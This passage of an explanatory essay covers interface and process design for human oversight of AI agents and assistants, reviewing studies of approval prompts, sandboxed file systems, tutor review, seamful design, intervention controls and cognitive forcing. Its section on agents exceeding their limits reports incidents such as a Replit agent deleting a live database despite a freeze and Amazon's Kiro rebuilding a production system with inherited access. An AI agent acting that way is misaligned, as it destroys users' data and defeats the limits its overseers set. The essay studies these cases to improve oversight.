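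Their proposed remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without the agent and planted errors to test the reviewer's attention. They concede that measuring attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Many of these measures also need an employer. A freelancer who supervises her own agent has nobody to take the next shift, and she can't easily plant an error that she won't recognise. She could, as they also suggest, let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then review all the changes together.

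### Could better tools do the job?

De Masi is more optimistic about the text window in which many coding agents run. Requests, explanations, proposed actions and approvals all appear in one stream, so the user doesn't have to open a separate log to see what happened. She can also change a plan before the agent starts on it. In one of De Masi's examples, an agent proposes to check email formats, check password strength and update the tests. The user drops the password check and asks for unique usernames instead. This one answer gives her more influence over what the agent does than approving three commands one after another would have.

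De Masi did not test the paper's argument with users and says that controlled studies are still necessary. The argument is weakest in cases like the Codex prompt, where a user could read every character of the command and still not know what it would change. Most people will also read only a small part of a long stream. Transparency helps most when the text describes the effect of an action, as a diff does.

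Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system based on that idea. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and takes a snapshot after each command so the agent can undo its work. Before an agent accesses sensitive places such as the user's home folder, YoloFS asks the user for permission and names the file and the operation, because once a secret has been read, that can't be undone. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the job, but YoloFS still held them for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed fewer answers from the user. YoloFS's designers ran these tests themselves. Users who accept the final list of changes without reading it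 lose much of the benefit.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the user's work to before the agent starts. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's letters and appointments, dozens of items an hour. If she approved each reply, she might as well write them herself, and if she only looked at monthly patterns, she could miss a breach of confidence. Instead, she writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and consult her. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises what she wrote.

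Good managers do something similar when they delegate, but they can rely on a colleague's training and ask whether he sees why a matter is delicate. Baum and colleagues point out that a principal can't rely on an agent in this way, so she has to spell out much more. They also conclude that she must answer for what the agent does even when she isn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions. That seems fair to a company with a legal department, but it is harder on someone who accepted the default settings, and it could make her another moral crumple zone.

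Yan's experiment raises doubts about this approach but doesn't refute it, because Baum and colleagues want people to keep revising their rules, whereas Yan's participants had one simulated day and four broad categories. "Never delete anything" is too strict for most people, so they choose "ask". A rule such as "delete temporary files you created yourself, and ask about everything else" would settle more cases in advance, but many users don't know enough to write it.

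Automated review avoids that work. The model did well in Yan's experiment, referring all seven excessive actions to the user and letting through only necessary ones. Users then approved 46 per cent of the actions they should arguably have questioned. The filter saved them eight prompts but didn't make them stricter about the remaining ten. However, the model judged only 18 scripted actions, and Yan cites a separate test in which automated permission systems missed some cases when requests were ambiguous.

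Wang, Li and Tian object that no model can reliably infer permission from a vague request. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files are confidential, and even a more capable model couldn't identify them unless somebody told it. Text that misleads the agent might also mislead its reviewer. They accept that a model can recognize clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions, but want people to decide the cases that depend on facts only they know.

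### When the agent doesn't keep to its limits

All these arrangements assume that the agent stays within its task and permissions, which depends partly on the model. In 56 of the 290 reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes the instruction was still available to the model. In other cases, the harness had dropped it while condensing a long conversation to save space, so limits that a user stated clearly in the morning could be missing by the afternoon.

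In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a business's live database even though the business's founder had declared a freeze on all changes. The director at Meta may have had a similar experience. Yan describes what appears to be the same incident and reports that the user had told the agent to "confirm before acting". Both people had set a limit in words, but the agents could still carry out the forbidden actions. If the harness or the database had refused the command, the limit would have held regardless of what the model produced.

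This is also the best reason to think that approval will still be necessary as models improve. More reliable models should follow instructions more often, and developers want that. When Wu and colleagues asked what would justify more autonomy, 66 per cent of the answers mentioned reliability, but 59 per cent also asked for agents whose actions people can limit, observe or reverse. Users need those protections most when the model does something they didn't expect.

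Even a limit outside the model can fail if the agent inherits a person's authority. Amazon required two people to approve changes to certain live systems. Wang and colleagues report that in December 2025 its coding agent, Kiro, received the elevated access of the engineer who had assigned it a bug to fix, and nobody gave the second approval. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the system, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. The affected customers had never seen a prompt. Amazon tightened its review requirements afterwards.

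## Interfaces redesigned to show where control lies

The clerks, doctors and developers in the earlier cases mostly had to use whatever interface their employer or supplier gave them. In *action research*, researchers change a workplace while they study it, with the help of the people who work there. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes three months of action research with eight tutors on a university statistics course.

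### Eight tutors and a chat assistant

An AI assistant discussed exercises with the course's 159 students in a chat window. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write down what the assistant should have done differently. The assistant answered students whether or not a tutor read anything, and the tutors saw a conversation only afterwards, so they could not help the student in it. They could do little for the next student either, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before letting them affect what students saw.

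One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings. The team also gave out four questionnaires and held workshops after six and twelve weeks. At the first workshop, tutors described the work as boring and tiring, and seven of the eight questioned whether their comments had any effect. One said correcting the assistant's misbehaviour felt like "a dopamine hit". Another said the work was not really a tutor's job.

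In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing conversations, for example by length
- a button for saving a conversation for later
- an inbox where tutors received comments on their feedback
- a page for sharing interesting conversations with the other tutors
- a way to send a message to the student
- new instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' comments, to keep explanations of context short and give less away in its hints.

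The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. The filter let them concentrate on conversations they found worthwhile, and several said the sharing page brought them closer to their colleagues. They had already been swapping anonymised conversations through private channels. Between the workshops, all but one tutor came to feel more competent at the task.

Although the tutors praised the sharing page, all but one rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less so. The researchers suspect that a little contact made the tutors notice how much was missing. The result could also be chance, since only eight people answered, near the end of a busy term.

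At the second workshop, all eight tutors still raised doubts about whether their work mattered. The researchers had used the tutors' comments to change the assistant only once, so most of what the tutors wrote had no visible result. One tutor used the student messages to write corrections meant for the AI, apparently looking for a control that would reach it.

Faas and colleagues conclude that better interfaces can't solve this. If nobody acts on a reviewer's comments, an interface can only make that more obvious. Nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave, either, and one tutor noticed that they had judged similar conversations in opposite ways. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but the people who run the course have to choose the standard.

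The study measured how the work felt but didn't count the errors that tutors caught. Tutors also had the new interface for only about three weeks. Less bored tutors may well be more careful, but the filter could work against that if they pick the liveliest conversations and never open a dull one in which the assistant taught a student the wrong formula.

Some of the ideas came from earlier workshops with psychologists and computer scientists, described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or to learn the system's weaknesses and look for points it had wrongly awarded. Directing people's attention to likely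 mistakes is a better reason to have a filter than boredom is.

### Choosing which seams to show

To look in the right places, a reviewer needs to know what the system's designers failed to allow for. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applies seamful design to explainable AI (XAI). It defines a seam as a mismatch between what an AI system's designers assumed and the conditions in which people use it. Seamful design shows users selected seams.

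Their example is a loan officer, Nadia, whose software has refused a loan to Ahmed, a good customer. The software lists the factors behind its decision, and nothing looks wrong. But it was last updated in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three active loans. New regulations in 2021 raised the limit to five, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew that the software predated the new limit, she would have grounds to ask for a manual review. Even a perfectly accurate list of factors may not help her, because the mistake lies in a rule that has since changed.

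Ehsan and colleagues propose three steps for finding such seams, ideally before a system goes into use:

1. Designers, and preferably users too, imagine a *breakdown*, such as loan officers relying on the software too much.
2. They ask what they would do to cause that breakdown on purpose, a technique that engineers use in fields such as nuclear power. They work through six stages of the system's life, from collecting data to updating the software, and write down each seam as a gap between what they expected and what could really happen.
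3. They choose which seams to show. A seam belongs on the officer's screen if it helps her act on a recommendation, gives her grounds to reject it, or lets her adapt it to a purpose the designers didn't plan for. The others can stay hidden.

The researchers tried the process with 43 people, in sessions averaging 65 minutes. Five participants were loan officers, and most of the others designed, built, managed or studied AI systems. They came up with 85 seams and chose to show 47, of which 35 arose while the system was in use rather than during development. The worksheet encouraged this to some extent, because three of its six stages covered use. Even so, an explanation of how the model weighs its inputs would probably leave out many of those 35.

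Every participant found at least one seam, and several enjoyed playing the villain. Participants also warned that too many seams on one screen, which some called "seam bloat", could overwhelm the officer. They wanted to know how much each seam mattered, since one that affects 35 per cent of decisions deserves attention before one that affects 10 per cent, and they wanted the screen to suggest what to do about each seam.

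Participants also expected disputes within companies, for instance when a product team wants to hide a seam that an ethics team wants to show. The process doesn't prevent the product team from winning. A lender could go through all three steps, find the outdated loan limit and leave it off Nadia's screen because manual reviews are expensive.

Ehsan and colleagues call their findings formative, meaning they help develop the method but don't evaluate its effects. No officer used the chosen seams to decide on real loans, so we don't know whether the seams would have helped officers catch more wrong refusals. In *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), Ehsan and Riedl later described all 43 participants as "real-world AI users", which makes the test sound closer to a bank's daily work than it was.

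Ehsan and Riedl also recommend showing users what their colleagues did with earlier recommendations, and why. In their example, a salesman who trusts an AI system's suggested price loses the client. He might have reconsidered the price if he had seen that more than 65 per cent of his colleagues had rejected the system's prices. He might also have simply copied them, so the reasons are more useful than the percentage. This approach needs no access to the inside of the model, which is an advantage with large language models, because a salesman couldn't interpret their billions of parameters even if the supplier published them.

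### An exception that ends by itself

Knowing about the old loan limit helps Nadia only if she can do something about it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes what an interface needs to make this possible. Herrmann uses *intervention* to mean that a person changes what an automated process does in one case or for a limited time, after which the process resumes. This differs from an emergency stop, which shuts down a process that may be awkward to restart, and from reconfiguration, which changes how the system treats every later case.

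Herrmann's best example is the automatic brake in a lorry. The system may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch it off and sometimes forget to switch it on again. He suggests a button that suspends the system for a set time and signals when it is active again. The driver then avoids the unwanted braking without losing protection for the rest of the journey.

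The signal is essential. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also resumed by itself, but with no signal to the crew.

Herrmann's requirements are easier to assess on a particular screen. Take the imaginary insurance clerk whose "Approve" button did nothing. Suppose the software has refused a claim for storm damage, and she suspects that it misread the builder's report. Her employer could redesign the screen like this:

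| Requirement | On the clerk's screen |
|---|---|
| Information for deciding whether to intervene | The rule behind the refusal, and what the software extracted from the builder's report |
| Visible division of control | "The software has refused this claim. The letter goes out at midnight unless you hold it." |
| Clear start and end | "Held from 4.10 pm today until noon on Friday", which colleagues who answer the claimant's calls can also see |
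| Quick access and quick exit | A "Hold" button beside the letter, which changes to "Release" |
| Undo | A button that restores the original letter and amount if her changes were a mistake |
| A choice of interventions | Hold the letter, correct the misread report, or set the rule aside for this claim |
| A record | A box for her reason, and a count of how often clerks have intervened over each rule |

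She could now change the result as well as delay it. Herrmann says an automated system can take in bad information, decide badly or act badly, and the three interventions correspond to these failures. If the software misread one report, the clerk can correct that and leave the rule alone. If the record shows that clerks set aside the same rule 30 times a month, the insurer should change the rule instead of relying on them to keep correcting its results.

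Two of the requirements need care in this office. "Undo" can cover only what hasn't been sent, so after midnight the screen should offer a correction letter and show that the first one has gone. The automatic end of the hold is harder to get right. A lorry driver is usually safer when the brake assistant comes back on, but if the clerk is ill on Friday, the disputed refusal goes out at noon. It would be better for the hold to end by passing the claim to a colleague.

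The new screen also wouldn't protect the clerk from a manager who reverses every hold. Herrmann accepts this point and argues that many employees will reject an AI result only if their organisation backs them. He says that no empirical study has produced such requirements. He derived his from established design principles and examples, and he knows of no complete intervention interface that researchers could test. Laboratory tests would also be difficult, because people intervene in rare situations that are hard to plan or repeat.

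### Making people think first

Even with the new screen, a clerk could release every letter without reading it. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can continue. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI designers did. For example, a doctor may have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. An AI system might delay its recommendation or prompt the user to justify her decision.

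The best-known study of cognitive forcing in AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, the study found that forcing people to think reduced their over-reliance on AI advice compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Explanations alone can increase over-reliance, because people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

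That research concerned decisions for which the AI gave a recommendation. A language model may instead propose a plan of several steps and then produce a long document, which is more work to check. Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on such plans with 214 people who did writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. When a participant asked for help, the model produced a plan and a draft. Most participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft.

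One group had to identify unstated assumptions behind the plan. For example, a plan to summarise reviews might work only if they all concern the same version of the product. A second group considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group answered none. Everyone then judged whether the draft was ready and gave the model further instructions.

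The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Combining them with the what-if questions brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Yet people found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose between the two versions by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

This is encouraging because older work suggested that forcing had to be unpleasant to be effective. Perhaps people can compare an assumption with their task, whereas a what-if question requires them to imagine a draft that doesn't exist. The experiment covered only writing tasks, though, and a wrong assumption is usually easier to spot in a product summary than in a program or a treatment plan. Participants' familiarity with AI and thinking habits also influenced whether they changed their minds about a draft, so the same question may help some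 users more than others.

### What friction costs

Designers call anything that slows a user down *friction*, and for decades they have mostly tried to remove it, with good reason. If an assistant saves someone 30 seconds on an email but asks questions that take her a minute to answer, she would do better to write the email herself. She may also switch the questions off, as some users of coding agents do with approval prompts. A mild check may therefore protect people better than a strict one that they turn off.

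A deeper objection is that people delegate work precisely because they don't want to control every step. Herrmann largely agrees. He writes that people with several automated systems at home or at work have neither the time nor the capacity to watch them all, and that someone who has to intervene routinely needs a different system or a better configuration. People who are constantly suspicious also waste effort on checking and may reject good results.

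The objection is convincing only against constant control. Someone who hires a removal firm doesn't want to approve each box, but she expects a call before the firm throws away her piano.

People may also put up with more friction than designers expect if it achieves something. One of the statistics tutors objected to the reviews because they were "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", not because they took time.

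### Where to interrupt

If people can't check everything, designers have to decide when to interrupt them. Three common rules are to do so when the stakes are high, when an action can't be undone, or when the system is uncertain. A rough formula shows how these rules fit together. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that the person notices if the system asks her, *H* the harm that nobody could repair later, and *c* the cost of asking, in the same units as the harm. Asking is worthwhile when:

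*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose one action in 200 is wrong, the user notices half of the wrong ones, and each check takes 20 seconds. On average, she has to make 400 checks to catch one mistake, which takes about two hours and 13 minutes. That is worthwhile if the mistake would have erased a company's live database, but not if it would have misnamed a file.

The rule about uncertainty is a way of estimating *p*, while stakes and reversibility affect *H*. A good backup lowers *H*, so the system can ask less often without exposing the user to more harm. Cognitive forcing is meant to raise *d*, but it also raises *c*. Each needless prompt adds to approval fatigue, which lowers *d*, so a question about a misnamed file can make a later question about the database less useful.

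There is little evidence for the rules. The reversibility rule has been partly tested in the file system YoloFS, where it saved users effort. But the test doesn't show that people answered the remaining prompts better.

Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline applied a version of the stakes rule by requiring a supervisor's approval to screen out the reports with the highest risk scores. The extra step didn't make workers accept the scores automatically, but the study of the faulty scores can't show whether it improved their decisions.

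The uncertainty rule works only if the system can recognise when it may be wrong and is designed to alert someone when it does. Waymo's cars ask for help when they can't resolve a situation, whereas the Uber test car kept reclassifying the pedestrian without warning the employee in time. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so it couldn't tell that the reading was wrong. A system that asks for help only when it is uncertain would therefore miss its confident mistakes, which may be the most dangerous.

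Yan's experiment came closest to comparing selective friction with friction everywhere. People who saw only the prompts a model picked for them blocked almost as many excessive actions as people who saw every prompt, at least in a simulation with clearly scripted tasks.

None of these studies compared stakes, reversibility and uncertainty as rules for placing prompts. Researchers could do so by giving several groups of users the same agent and the same tasks, with some harmful actions planted among them, and using a different rule for each group. Every group would have to get the same number of prompts, because otherwise a rule could perform better just because it produced more of them.
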